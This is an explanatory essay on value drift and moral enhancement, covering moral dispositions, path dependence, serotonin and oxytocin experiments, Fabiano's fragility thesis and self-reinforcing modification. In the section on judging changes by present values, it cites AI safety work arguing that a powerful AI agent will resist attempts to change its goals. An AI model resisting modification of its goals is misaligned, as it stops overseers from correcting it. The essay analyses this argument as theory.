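# Value drift when people can change each other's moral dispositions

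## Moral dispositions, value drift and path dependence

Value drift is cumulative change in people's values that nobody chose as a whole. Some drift is always happening, because parents, schools, laws and wars leave each generation with somewhat different morals from the one before. It might go much further if people could deliberately and reliably change one another's moral dispositions, whether by drugs, genes, training or some method not yet invented. The people they changed would later help decide on the next change, using their altered standards. A small error or arbitrary preference early on could therefore make a large difference to people's values many generations later.

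Much of the relevant writing belongs to a debate about moral enhancement that took shape in 2008. Douglas (2008) defined the term in *Moral Enhancement* and defended one mild form of the practice. In the same year, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that humanity must use technology to become more cooperative if it is to survive threats such as nuclear proliferation. Several critics doubt that the technology is feasible, but Fabiano (2020) points out in *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions* that clumsy attempts would change people too. The problem of value drift therefore does not depend on anyone getting the technology right.

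### What a moral disposition is

A moral disposition, or moral trait, is a stable tendency to feel, judge or act in morally relevant ways across many situations. It differs from a single act, a moral belief or a desire for one particular outcome. Suppose Ines fishes in a bay with forty other boats, and all the owners have agreed to limit their catch. Staying within the limit one day is weak evidence that she is cooperative, since the harbour master may have been watching. She may believe that everyone ought to respect the limit and still cheat most nights. Or she may want to keep her bargain with the man in the next boat because she likes him. She has a cooperative disposition only if she tends to give weight to other people's outcomes in the bay, on the school committee and in her dealings with strangers. Psychologists call the way a person weighs their own and other people's outcomes a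 social value orientation, and Fabiano treats cooperativeness as a trait of that kind.

Kelters (2022), in *Understanding the Ethics of Changing Moral Dispositions*, distinguishes moral ideals from moral dispositions, which helps describe the gap between what Ines believes and what she tends to do. A moral ideal is a picture of a better self, together with some motivation to become like it. A moral disposition is whatever in her psychology governs her conduct. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that such a gap exists, holding that whoever acts as if something is good thereby shows that she thinks it good. Kelters convincingly rejects this because people plainly do fail to live as they think they should. He imagines one vegetarian who gives in to the smell of sausages while still thinking that he ought not to eat meat, and another who gives in and then talks himself out of his vegetarian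 principles. Their dispositions have changed in the same way, but only the second man's ideals have changed.

Kelters counts very narrow tendencies as moral dispositions, such as lying to insurers but never to lawyers. Fabiano wants more breadth. In Fabiano's example, a drug that removed a judge's racial bias from everything he did would change a trait, but one that removed it only when he decided racially sensitive cases would not. The broad sense is more useful for questions about drift, because a change confined to those cases is unlikely to have much effect on what the judge wants for himself or his children.

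### Desires about desires

People have desires about their own desires. Ines may feel tempted to overfish tonight and wish she weren't tempted. In a 1971 paper, excerpted on a Pomona College course page, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire to do something a first-order desire and a desire about one's desires a second-order desire. He thought only humans were capable of second-order desires, although he granted that some other animals want, choose and even seem to deliberate. "Higher-order desire" is the general term for any desire about one's own desires.

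Fabiano argues that cooperativeness is a higher-order desire, because a first-order one would have to consist of a separate desire for every cooperative outcome, including outcomes in situations that have not arisen. He finds it more plausible that a cooperative person desires to desire such outcomes, and that this standing desire produces desires for particular outcomes as situations arise. Without a higher-order desire, he thinks, consistent conduct across different situations would be an odd coincidence.

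This doesn't seem to follow, because habit or temperament can also produce a consistent pattern. Wolves reliably hunt together even though, if Frankfurt is right, they have no second-order desires. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people with a moral disposition often approve of it and want to keep it. That is enough to raise the worry about drift, but the worry then depends on whether people have these attitudes. Ines has a motive to become more cooperative if she is glad to be cooperative and wishes she were more so, but she has no particular motive if she cooperates out of habit and gives it no thought.

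### Modification, enhancement and the means of both

A moral modification is a deliberate change to someone's moral dispositions, whether or not it improves them. Levy, Douglas and colleagues use the phrase a little more broadly in *Disease, Normality and Current Pharmacological Moral Modification*, applying it to the unintended moral side effects of ordinary medication.

A moral enhancement is a moral modification that can be expected to produce better motives or conduct. Under Douglas's original definition, a person morally enhances herself if the alteration can reasonably be expected to leave her with morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. One motive may therefore get worse as long as the whole set is expected to improve. Because the definition depends on expectation, a drug that backfires may still have been an enhancement when she took it. Persson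 and Savulescu's definition, which *Rage against the authority machines* quotes, concerns a person's disposition to try to do what she *thinks* she morally ought to do. By itself, that definition would count a fanatic who became more resolute as morally enhanced. Douglas's definition avoids this result but leaves open which view of good motives is correct, so in practice the people who apply it have to supply a standard, and they will use their own.

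Fabiano examines what he calls deep moral enhancement, a technological change aimed directly at moral traits that is either large in the individual or moves a population outside normal human variation. A drug that only slightly reduced people's favouritism towards their own group would qualify if a large share of humanity took it.

Who changes whom matters for value drift, because someone who modifies other people can install standards in them that they would never have picked. The man in Douglas's example, who freely decides to take a pill, at least starts from his own ideals. Modifying someone else also raises the question of power, which Kelters treats separately under interpersonal concerns. Fabiano sets aside the distinction between modifying oneself and modifying others as irrelevant to how unpredictable an intervention is.

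The means also differ, since persuasion at its best works by giving people reasons. Kelters compares two people who give a tenth of their income to charity and think that they ought to give a fifth. Annie watches accurate news reports about the people her money would help, and their suffering moves her to give more. Bernard listens to a charismatic crowd chanting in favour of charity, learns nothing, and ends up giving as much as Annie. Most readers will probably share Kelters's sense that Bernard's method is somehow worse, even though he chose to use it on himself. So people can change themselves, as well as others, either through reasons or by bypassing them.

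Upbringing is harder to classify because small children cannot yet weigh reasons, and Kelters says that his account does not apply to them. Fabiano thinks that most current moral education may inhibit particular behaviours but is unlikely to change stable personality traits permanently, and he regards this weakness as a safety margin.

Direct intervention acts on the brain or body. Fabiano cites experiments in which people with raised serotonin cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do badly if both cheat), and people with lowered serotonin cooperated less. He calls the findings tentative. Even if they hold, a different choice in a laboratory game falls short of a changed disposition.

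### What counts as drift

Some writers use "value drift" for any change in values over time. Others use it only for a loss of commitment, as when a student who gives to charity every month has stopped by forty and no longer minds. A neutral definition is better suited to change over generations, because anyone who calls the change a loss is already judging it by the first generation's standards.

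The neutral definition excludes reasoned revisions and planned changes that turn out as intended, and the bay can illustrate both. Suppose the fishers have only ever rescued boats from their own village. They learn that crews from the next village have been towing in the fishers' disabled boats for years, and they begin to return the favour. This is a reasoned revision, because they have become more cooperative for a reason they would have accepted beforehand. For a planned change, suppose the village decides to bring up its children to treat outsiders as fairly as neighbours, and thirty years later the children do so, to roughly the degree their parents had in mind.

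Suppose instead that each generation finds cooperativeness attractive and raises its children to be slightly more accommodating than itself. After ten generations, nobody in the bay will refuse any request, including requests from trawler fleets that take all its fish. Nobody chose this outcome, although each generation deliberately made the small change that led to it. The same kind of drift could equally well have led to something much better than the founders could imagine.

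The line between value drift and reasoned revision is not sharp, since a long series of good arguments can also lead to values that nobody aimed at. One rough test is whether the people at the start would accept the final values if they heard the reasons for them while their own dispositions stayed the same. The test is rough because a person with very little sympathy may be unable to appreciate some good reasons.

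### Path dependence

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on early events and their order, not only on lasting conditions. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives the example of jurors who state their opinions in turn. If the order in which the others spoke sways each juror, the same twelve people might convict or acquit on the same evidence depending on who went first. If each juror only counts the votes so far, the past still matters, but only through the tally. Page would reserve the term "path dependence" for cases where order matters, and calls cases where only the tally matters "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path").

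Order can affect behaviour as well as verdicts. Bednar and Page (2018), in *When Order Affects Performance*, model people who carry habits learned under older institutions into new ones, so that the same law may work differently in places with different histories. Moral modifications could have a similar effect. Suppose one drug strengthens loyalty to friends and another strengthens fairness to strangers. A village that took the loyalty drug first might then refuse the fairness drug for fear that it would lead people to betray their friends, whereas a village that took the fairness drug first might willingly take both.

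Self-reinforcement does not guarantee path dependence. Page's counterexample is the early car market. Petrol, steam and electric cars all gained from their own success, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But he thinks petrol would win almost every time if history were rerun, because people could carry it in a can and most Americans lived in the country. Values might behave the same way, with each step encouraging the next but every starting point leading to the same end.

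A theorem that Page relies on makes the condition more exact. If a process has a finite number of possible states, the chances of moving between them stay fixed over time, and some route leads from any state to any other, then the long-run frequency of each state doesn't depend on what happened early on. For early choices to matter permanently, at least one of these assumptions has to fail. A change in people's standards isn't enough to make one fail, because their current standards can be counted as part of the state. But new technology might keep changing the chances, or people might reach a state that everyone in it refuses to leave. Even if all the assumptions hold, returning to an earlier state might take ten thousand years, which for most purposes is the same as never returning. Page makes a similar point about processes with a very large number of states.

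Path dependence is different from unpredictability. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, but early tosses have no effect on later ones. In one of Page's models, someone randomly draws one of two coloured balls from an urn and throws the other away, after which every outcome is certain. Page also distinguishes dependence on early events from chaos, in which a fully deterministic process magnifies tiny initial differences. Early events in a path-dependent process usually only change the odds of later ones, much as courts tend to follow precedent but sometimes overturn it. In moral modification, better testing would reduce uncertainty about what a drug does, but a community that knew exactly what every drug did could still end up with different moral dispositions depending on which one it took first.

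Early events may already have done a good deal to shape human moral traits. Fabiano applies the term "frozen accident" to these traits, meaning a small chance event that sets an irreversible course. He suggests that if our ancestors had not lived in small, isolated communities, people today might have different intuitions about whether they may ignore suffering in distant countries. That is plausible, but nobody can rerun human evolution to check, and, as the car market illustrates, a history full of accidents may still have had only one likely outcome.

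### The loop

Suppose the fishing village obtains a drug that makes people more cooperative. The villagers decide on the first dose using the values they hold at the time. The drug changes the dispositions of those who take it, and perhaps also their views of how cooperative people should be. They then help decide on the next dose and on what to teach or give the children. These decisions affect whether present values survive in the people who come later, which Fabiano calls value heritability.

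If the drug altered only what Ines does, she could go on judging further doses by her old ideals, like the vegetarian who eats sausages and disapproves of himself. If her ideals also shift to fit her conduct, she will judge further doses by the new ideals. Fabiano's view that traits are higher-order desires implies that her ideals will usually shift. On Kelters's looser view, they will shift only sometimes, and how often is an empirical question.

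The loop can go wrong in four places. The first is the intervention itself, since a drug for cooperation may make the villagers loyal to each other and hostile to the next village. The second is the desire for more, since people who wanted a single moderate dose may find afterwards that they want a second and a third. The third is the next generation, where parents whose standards have changed choose for children who never held the old standards and so cannot compare the two. The fourth is the spread through society, where a disposition may become common because its holders are rich, persuasive or convenient as neighbours, whatever its moral merits.

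## What happens when a moral trait is changed, and why the results are hard to predict

Drugs can change how people make some moral choices, at least while the drugs are active. The supporting experiments mostly used small groups of volunteers and simple games, and later research has cast serious doubt on one of the best-known findings. Fabiano argues that altering moral traits with technology is unusually likely to produce unexpected results. If he is right, even the first dose might change the fishing village's values in ways nobody intended.

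### Serotonin and harm

Serotonin is a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. Citalopram, a common antidepressant, strengthens those signals by slowing how quickly the cells reabsorb serotonin. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, a placebo, and a drug that acts on a different brain chemical. The experiment was double-blind, but it had only 24 volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

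The volunteers judged dilemmas in which someone could save several lives by doing something terrible to one innocent person. On citalopram they were more likely to call the act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. On citalopram they rejected fewer unfair offers. Both effects were stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

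It is not obvious that these people had become morally better. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on total welfare, may think it a mistake to let five people die to spare one. Someone who stops rejecting unfair offers may have become kinder, but she has also stopped enforcing a norm of fairness. *Normal Human Variation* describes how the philosopher John Harris, who supports most other kinds of human enhancement, repeatedly cited the citalopram results in his objections to moral enhancement by drugs.

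A later experiment gives a clearer picture of what citalopram does. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 volunteers either citalopram or a placebo. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, which would go either to them or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, the experimenters carried out one choice that a computer had picked. Leaving aside a correction for people's dislike of losses, the formula they used to describe the choices was

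ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Here Δm is the extra money on offer, Δs is the number of extra shocks, ΔV is how attractive the person finds the trade, and κ is her aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of zero will accept any number of shocks for money, while someone with a κ close to one will give up a great deal of money to avoid a single shock. Each person has one κ for shocks to herself and another for shocks to the stranger.

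On placebo, people were on average more reluctant to hurt the stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram raised both values of κ by about the same amount. The price people put on a shock rose from 35p to 60p when they would receive it, and from 44p to 73p when the stranger would. So the drug made people more averse to harm in general, but it doesn't seem to have made them care more about others relative to themselves. Anyone who expected from the 2010 results that citalopram would make people more altruistic would have been wrong.

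In a companion experiment, 86 volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that raises dopamine levels. Levodopa reduced the extra weight people gave to the stranger's pain, and on average they chose to give the stranger ten more shocks over the experiment. This effect was smaller than citalopram's, and the statistical evidence for it was fairly weak.

The evidence on cooperation comes from smaller or less direct experiments. Tse and Bond (2002), in *Serotonergic intervention affects both social dominance and affiliative behaviour*, recruited ten pairs of flatmates. One member of each pair took citalopram for two weeks and a placebo for another two, with a two-week gap between them. At the end of each period, that person played a game with a stranger secretly working for the experimenters. (Fabiano describes the game as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but Tse and Bond call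 it the Mixed-motive game.) On citalopram, people awarded themselves fewer points and sent more cooperative messages. They also made eye contact in a more dominant way, and their flatmates rated them as less submissive. A villager who took citalopram to become a better neighbour might therefore also become harder to overrule at meetings.

Other researchers have lowered serotonin instead. Wood and colleagues (2006) did this by depleting healthy adults' tryptophan, which the body uses to make serotonin, and Fabiano cites their study for the link between low serotonin and less cooperation. He also cites Bilderbeck and colleagues (2014), who found that people with lowered serotonin were more likely to take too much from a shared resource, which is very close to the situation in Ines's bay. But these findings don't show that extra serotonin would improve cooperation in people who already have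 enough.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and social attachment. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues had male students in Zurich inhale oxytocin or a placebo and then play a trust game for real money. An investor and a trustee each start with 12 units. The investor can send some or all of his units to the trustee, and the experimenters triple whatever he sends. The trustee then decides how much to send back. If the investor sends everything, the trustee has 48 units and can keep them all.

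The 29 investors who took oxytocin sent 17% more on average than the 29 who took the placebo. The maximum was sent by 45% of the oxytocin group and 21% of the placebo group. The p-value was 0.029 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.058, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Oxytocin made no difference when a random mechanism decided how much investors got back, so it apparently had not just made people careless about risk. It also had no effect on how much trustees returned, so even at face value the experiment showed that oxytocin made people more trusting but no more trustworthy. If the whole village took such a drug, cheaters might benefit most.

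Later studies have mostly failed to find a general effect on trust. *Oxytocin and Trust* reports a much larger experiment on 677 men in Germany and Belgium. Declerck, Boone and colleagues had predicted that oxytocin would increase trust most among men who had briefly met before playing. It didn't, and the meeting may even have made the men feel less connected to one another. In *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, Kroll and colleagues tested another 211 people and combined the results with data on 321 men from the Declerck experiment. They found no evidence of an increase, and concluded that any effect must be too small for most laboratories to study. According to the review *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, the basic finding has not replicated well.

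Oxytocin may still affect some people. Declerck and her colleagues had noticed more trust among initially distrustful men who played anonymously, but they had not predicted this and urged caution. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues then tested the idea in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, a preregistered study of 359 distrustful men. The men given oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger than the men given a placebo, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026). This is much better evidence than the 2005 experiment provided. However, Kroll and colleagues found no sign that a person's initial level of trust made any difference, and the economist Ernst Fehr worked on the 2005, 2020 and 2026 experiments, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

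Differences between people can even reverse an effect. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the hormone increased donations among people who had faced more adversity as children. One study is weak evidence, especially in this field. But if results like these hold up, villagers could not predict a drug's effect on their village from its average effect on volunteers elsewhere, because the mix of people might be different.

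### From an afternoon to a lifetime

All of these experiments measured behaviour while the drug was active or soon after. Most used a single dose, and Crockett, Siegel and colleagues timed their task for peak absorption. The longest treatment, Tse and Bond's, lasted two weeks, and the same people took both the drug and the placebo, a design that works properly only if the drug's effect wears off. None of the experiments tested whether people kept their new tendencies afterwards, or whether they behaved differently at work or with their children, so they provide very little evidence about lasting moral traits.

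Many people take antidepressants for years, but evidence from long-term patients is hard to interpret. Fabiano cites work by Levy and colleagues as showing that antidepressants and drugs for attention disorders have modest effects on moral traits. However, someone who becomes more patient with her family after a year on citalopram may have changed only because she is less depressed.

### Deep moral enhancement and fragility

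Fabiano discusses deep moral enhancement, in which technology changes moral traits greatly in an individual or slightly in a large share of the population. In both forms, the main expected result must be better motives or conduct, and indirect effects don't count. A drug for short-term memory that also led people to make better moral decisions would not qualify, and neither would a camera in the harbour that stopped the fishers from cheating.

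This leaves out some changes that could matter just as much for value drift. If half of humanity took an antidepressant that happened to make them more averse to harm, moral traits might shift across the species without anyone intending it.

Fabiano defines fragility by comparison. One trait is more fragile than another under some modification if the actual result of modifying it is further from the reasonably expected result. If d(M, A) is the distance between the actual and expected results of performing modification M on trait A, then A is more fragile than B when

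d(M, A) > d(M, B)

Changing a moral trait affects people's motives, reasoning and conduct, as well as society. Fabiano's fragility thesis is that moral traits are more fragile than most physical or cognitive traits.

Known side effects do not make a trait fragile. If everyone in the village knows that the cooperation drug gives one person in five a headache, the headaches are part of the expected result, however unpleasant. Fragility also differs from uncertainty. The villagers might have no idea which of fifty levels of cooperativeness the drug will produce, but if all fifty are close to what they wanted, the trait is not very fragile. If they feel sure of what the drug will do but are badly wrong, the trait is fragile.

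Fabiano compares moral traits to a porcelain dish in the hands of a hyperactive toddler. Nobody can say exactly how the dish will break, but it can break in more ways than a stuffed animal can. Someone who foresees a particular accident can prevent it, so research could make moral traits less fragile, though merely knowing that they are fragile would not.

The definition is hard to apply. Unexpected feuds and unexpected heart attacks have no obvious common scale, and a drug for cooperation is a different modification from a drug for endurance. A single surprise might also be bad luck. A fair test would need many attempts to change both moral and non-moral traits, with predictions recorded beforehand, and nobody seems to have run one. The oxytocin research provides a small part of such a test, because Declerck and her colleagues did record their prediction. It failed, but mainly because the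 hormone did less than they expected, which is far milder than the severe catastrophes Fabiano has in mind.

As an example of something going badly wrong, he describes people with a medical electrode in a brain region associated with pleasure, who stimulated themselves compulsively and became apathetic about everything else. The 1986 report he cites concerns one patient. This case illustrates how a large increase in one good thing can crowd out others, but it can't show how often moral modifications would do the same.

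### Cooperation within groups and between them

Fabiano's main example is a drug that makes individuals more cooperative, which is the kind of moral enhancement that Persson and Savulescu call for. He thinks the drug could increase cooperation between individuals while reducing cooperation between groups, even though it sounds like one of the safest enhancements. This matters because, as Fabiano points out, avoiding global disasters depends more on cooperation between countries than between fellow citizens.

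The reason is that people tend to cooperate more readily with members of their own group than with outsiders, sometimes even at the outsiders' expense, which psychologists call parochialism. Suppose the drug makes Ines and her neighbours more willing to make sacrifices, but mostly for people in their own village. They keep to their catch limits and pay more into the village fund. When boats from the next village stray into the bay, the fund can now pay for a patrol boat, and plenty of villagers volunteer to crew it. This can happen without anyone becoming more hostile, because the villagers have become better at acting together, including when they fight the next village.

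Fabiano supports this with research on existing groups. He cites the psychologist Carsten De Dreu's claim that groups that cooperate most internally tend to cooperate least with other groups, and Cardenas and Mantilla's (2015) claim that competition between groups increases contributions within them. He also quotes Gary Bornstein, who thought the patriotic norms and punishments that hold a group together inevitably escalate its conflicts with others.

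But rivalry with other groups may cause cooperation within a group, whereas Fabiano's argument depends on cooperation causing rivalry. If so, cooperative groups will often have rivals even if becoming more cooperative doesn't create them. A drug would increase cooperation without first creating a rival, and it is hard to tell from existing groups what would happen then.

Oxytocin seems to offer more direct evidence, since experimenters can choose who receives it. Fabiano cites two reviews by De Dreu, one written with Mariska Kret, for the claim that the hormone increases cooperation and generosity but also favouritism towards one's own group. If so, a single substance would already have the double effect he fears. However, De Dreu and Kret link oxytocin to defending one's group, which is less alarming than attacking other groups.

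The larger problem is that this claim comes from the same field as the trust finding. Declerck and colleagues, in *Oxytocin and Trust*, describe the research that followed the 2005 experiment as inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, and complain that follow-up experiments too often had small samples. Their own results do not refute De Dreu, because a hormone could increase favouritism without increasing trust in strangers. Still, his findings need large, preregistered replications before researchers can place much confidence in them.

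Fabiano's other main support is a model of human evolution by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis. They used estimates of group size and food-sharing in the Palaeolithic to work out which combinations of traits could have spread. In their model, groups whose members cooperated without being parochial, or hostile to outsiders, lost out to other groups. Groups whose members were parochial but did little for each other also did badly. The groups that did well contained parochial cooperators, who would sacrifice themselves in fights with outsiders for the benefit of their companions. Fabiano infers that a drug is unlikely to activate brain networks that produce cooperation alone.

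This inference is weak even if the model is right about the Palaeolithic. The model is about why the two traits spread together, which they could have done without sharing a mechanism in the brain. Teeth and stomachs also evolved together, but pulling a tooth doesn't affect the stomach. Some people alive today cooperate without being parochial, as Fabiano accepts, so this combination is evidently possible for humans.

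In the body of the article, Fabiano writes that dispositions towards cooperation between individuals will *sometimes* increase competition between groups. In the abstract, he makes the stronger claim that a drug which dramatically increased individual cooperation would *likely* reduce cooperation between groups. The evidence supports the weaker claim. The danger is also easier to anticipate now that he has described it, and the makers of a cooperation drug could test how people who take it treat outsiders. He worries more broadly that society is a complex system that partly depends on patterns of individual behaviour, so changing those patterns could have many other paradoxical effects. That seems plausible, but parochialism is the only case he works out in detail.

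### What happens if favouritism goes down

Fabiano thinks that reducing parochialism itself could also backfire. If parochialism and cooperation are closely connected, lowering parochialism may lower cooperation. And if a drug made people indifferent to who belongs to which group, they might stop caring about anyone but themselves. He cites Hillie Aaldering's doctoral thesis (2014), according to which most people with little parochialism are individualists, who attend only to their own payoff.

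Ines could come to treat the next village exactly like her own either by caring about its fishers as much as she now cares about her neighbours, or by no longer caring about her neighbours. Aaldering found that many people who treat the two groups alike care about neither. This doesn't show which way Ines would go if a drug weakened her favouritism, because she would start out caring about her neighbours, and the individualists may never have cared about their own group. Fabiano concludes only that making people's morality more inclusive would not be trivial and would take a precise intervention.

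### The argument from accidents

Fabiano also has a general argument that does not depend on cooperation. Evolution builds new traits out of old ones that served other purposes. Chance events, such as hurricanes and migrations by small groups, determine which variants survive, and accidents of cultural history then add to their effects. Fabiano thinks these processes have left many marks on human moral traits, and he takes the marks as a sign that the traits are fragile.

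Fabiano asks the reader to imagine a dog that steals a book and buries it. When the owner finds the book weeks later, it is chewed, wet and stained, and a full explanation of its condition has to mention many separate events. If the dog had buried a wedding ring, a quick wash would have restored it. He thinks moral traits are like the book, whereas the ability of red blood cells to carry oxygen is more like the ring. That ability varies little between people, scientists understand it well, and athletes can already improve it with the drug EPO.

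This argument seems to confuse how easily a moral trait can be changed with how hard the effects are to predict. English spelling is full of historical accidents, yet an American publisher can change "colour" to "color" throughout a novel without any strange consequences. A history full of accidents does show that moral traits are open to change. To show that the changes would be surprising, Fabiano would need evidence that the parts of a moral trait interact in ways people don't understand.

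He answers the objection that bodies are also products of accident by saying that moral traits vary far more than bodies do. For example, all human societies share the same oxytocin receptor, yet their mating norms range from monogamy to polygamy and promiscuity. But a mating norm is not a moral trait in his sense, and this variation among people with similar biology may show only that culture has a large influence on norms.

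Fabiano's stronger point is that breaking something takes less knowledge than fixing it. So people will probably be able to change moral traits substantially before they know how to improve them safely. This argument does not depend on the details of evolutionary history, and the drug experiments fit it quite well. Researchers could shift people's choices with citalopram years before they tested whether it made them more averse to hurting others in particular or to harm in general.

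### Buchanan's reply

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that the human organism is like a house of cards that one small improvement could bring down. According to Fabiano, Buchanan argues that evolution tends to produce robust organisms, and that it does so in three main ways.

* **Redundancy** means that more than one part can do the same job. If a mutation disables one enzyme, for instance, another may take over its function.
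* **Modularity** means that organisms consist of fairly separate systems, so that a change to one need not affect the others.
* **Canalization** means that small differences in genes or surroundings often make no difference to the organism that develops. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, each of which specifies a building block of a protein, and a change in the third letter usually leaves the building block the same.

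If moral traits enjoy the same protections, a slightly mistaken modification should usually do limited damage.

Fabiano replies that these protections evolved against recurring threats. For example, cells are especially likely to misread the third letter, so it helps that this letter often doesn't matter. No organism has had the chance to evolve protection against technological changes to its own moral traits. He adds that more than 99.9% of all species have died out, mostly because their environments changed too drastically.

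The point about recurring threats weakens Buchanan's argument but doesn't defeat it, because protections can also work against new threats. People can donate a kidney because they can live with one, although kidneys did not evolve for transplant surgery. The extinction figures are less relevant because they concern whole species in changed environments, not a change to one trait in an otherwise healthy person.

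Fabiano's other reply is that moral traits are much less modular than most traits, because moral thinking draws on many connected brain systems. The citalopram results partly support this, since the drug affected people's aversion to their own pain as well as to other people's, and in Tse and Bond's experiment it affected dominance as well as cooperation. But citalopram acts on serotonin throughout the brain, so its range of effects may be due to the drug's imprecision more than to the trait's connections with others. A function that draws on many systems may also have more redundancy, since some systems might compensate for a change in another.

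Even if Buchanan is right about organisms, his argument does not address the worry about parochialism. Redundancy, modularity and canalization protect individual bodies. In the feud between the villages, each person's body and brain work properly and the drug has its intended effect. The harm comes from how the changed people behave as a group.

Fabiano concludes in his article that using technology to change moral traits substantially would probably do more harm than good. His arguments and evidence don't establish such a strong conclusion. He also views moral enhancement more favourably than this conclusion suggests. In his doctoral thesis, *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* (2018), he argues that deep moral enhancement would be extremely desirable under the right safeguards, because it could reduce the risk of disasters such as nuclear war.

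Even if moral traits are no more fragile than physical ones, a fairly predictable technology could start value drift, as long as it sometimes produced mistakes that the people it changed no longer wanted to correct. For example, if a cooperation drug unexpectedly makes the villagers hostile to outsiders, they may come to think that outsiders deserve the hostility. They would still regard heart damage from an endurance drug as bad and try to repair it.

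## How one change creates the wish for the next

People have to judge a possible change to their values by the values they already have. This protects them from some kinds of drift, because someone who loves peace will not knowingly take a drug that would make her love war. But if she takes a drug that alters her values slightly, she will judge the next drug by the altered values. A series of small changes, each of which looks good at the time, could leave her with values she would have refused to adopt in one step.

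### Judging a change by present values

Much of the formal work on this principle concerns artificial agents. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system will want to protect its goals. He imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning them. If the arsonist succeeded, the agent would later destroy the books it now wants to keep. The agent will resist because that result is terrible by its present goal. The same reasoning applies to people. If Ines wants peace between the villages, she has a reason to make sure she still wants it next year, because otherwise she probably won't work for it.

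According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a rational agent should change its goals if and only if it expects the change to serve its current goals better. This can happen when other agents notice the change and treat the agent better. A fisherman known for brawling might take a drug to reduce his aggression because nobody will crew with him, even though he sees nothing wrong with brawling. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor agent might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals. In such cases the agent approves of the change by its old values but will judge whatever comes next by its new ones. So drift can start for reasons other than wanting better values.

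Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and evaluates them by its current utility function. A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. People could easily fail to anticipate the consequences. Ines may foresee that a drug will make her gentler but not that her gentler self will want another dose. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a further assumption behind the result, that the agent's goals do not favour changing those goals. Moral ideals often do favour such a change, because anyone who wishes she were a better person already wants her motives to change.

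A series of small changes can also lead people to values they would refuse to adopt all at once. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Gandhi refuses. He is then offered the same amount for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be extremely peaceful. Suppose he thinks that five of these pills would be acceptable, but no more. After the fifth, he cares slightly less about pacifism than he did when he set that limit, and he sees no harm in another five. If he stays equally relaxed about each further 5%, he ends up killing everyone he meets.

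Gandhi needs a bribe for every pill because he never wants to become more violent. If the money ran out, he would stop. Fabiano's main example is more worrying because the person wants the change for its own sake.

### Steve keeps taking pills

Fabiano describes a man called Steve who thinks that all violence is wrong, but that life on Earth is worthwhile despite it. When he sees extreme injustice, he sometimes feels an urge to fight it with force. He wishes he didn't, so he takes a pill that makes him less aggressive, and he now thinks violence is even more wrong. He still occasionally wonders whether other goods could outweigh the badness of violence, but he has come to despise such thoughts, so he takes another pill to get rid of them. Eventually he is willing to take a pill that would make him sacrifice everything else for peace. He then believes that no number of happy lives could make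 up for the violence on Earth, and he comes to favour human extinction. The original Steve would never have taken a pill that led straight to this view.

Self-reinforcement occurs when a change in a disposition increases the desire for further change in the same direction. Fabiano thinks Steve would keep taking pills even if he had planned to become only moderately less aggressive. By the time he reached that point, the pills would have changed the dispositions that shape his decision about whether to stop. Whether the later Steve might be right is a separate question, which Douglas has raised about slippery slopes.

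Some invented numbers make the structure clearer. Suppose a person gives peace a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that nothing else matters to him. He starts at 0.50 and would ideally like to be at 0.60. Whatever his weight, he always wants to close a fifth of the remaining gap to 1, and each pill does exactly that. After n pills, his weight is

wₙ = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ

| Pills taken | Weight on peace | Weight he now wants | Distance from original ideal (0.60) |
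|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.744 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.744 | 0.795 | 0.144 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.346 |
| No limit | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 0.40 |

The person who takes the first pill judges outcomes by their distance from 0.60. If he takes one pill and stops, he lands exactly there, so the first pill is the right choice if he takes no more. If he never starts, he stays 0.10 away. If he starts and never stops, he ends up near 1, about 0.40 away, which by his original standards is four times as bad as never starting. He would have refused a single pill that took him straight to that point.

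By his original standards, two pills are still slightly better than none, but three are worse. Suppose he will either stop after one pill or go on indefinitely. He should then start only if the chance of going on is below a quarter, since a quarter of 0.40 is 0.10. So someone who foresees the whole sequence and doubts he could stop may have to turn down a pill that would have been good for him. Binding his later self would solve this problem, but Fabiano notes in his thesis that a commitment to stop would be hard to enforce if the technology were widespread.

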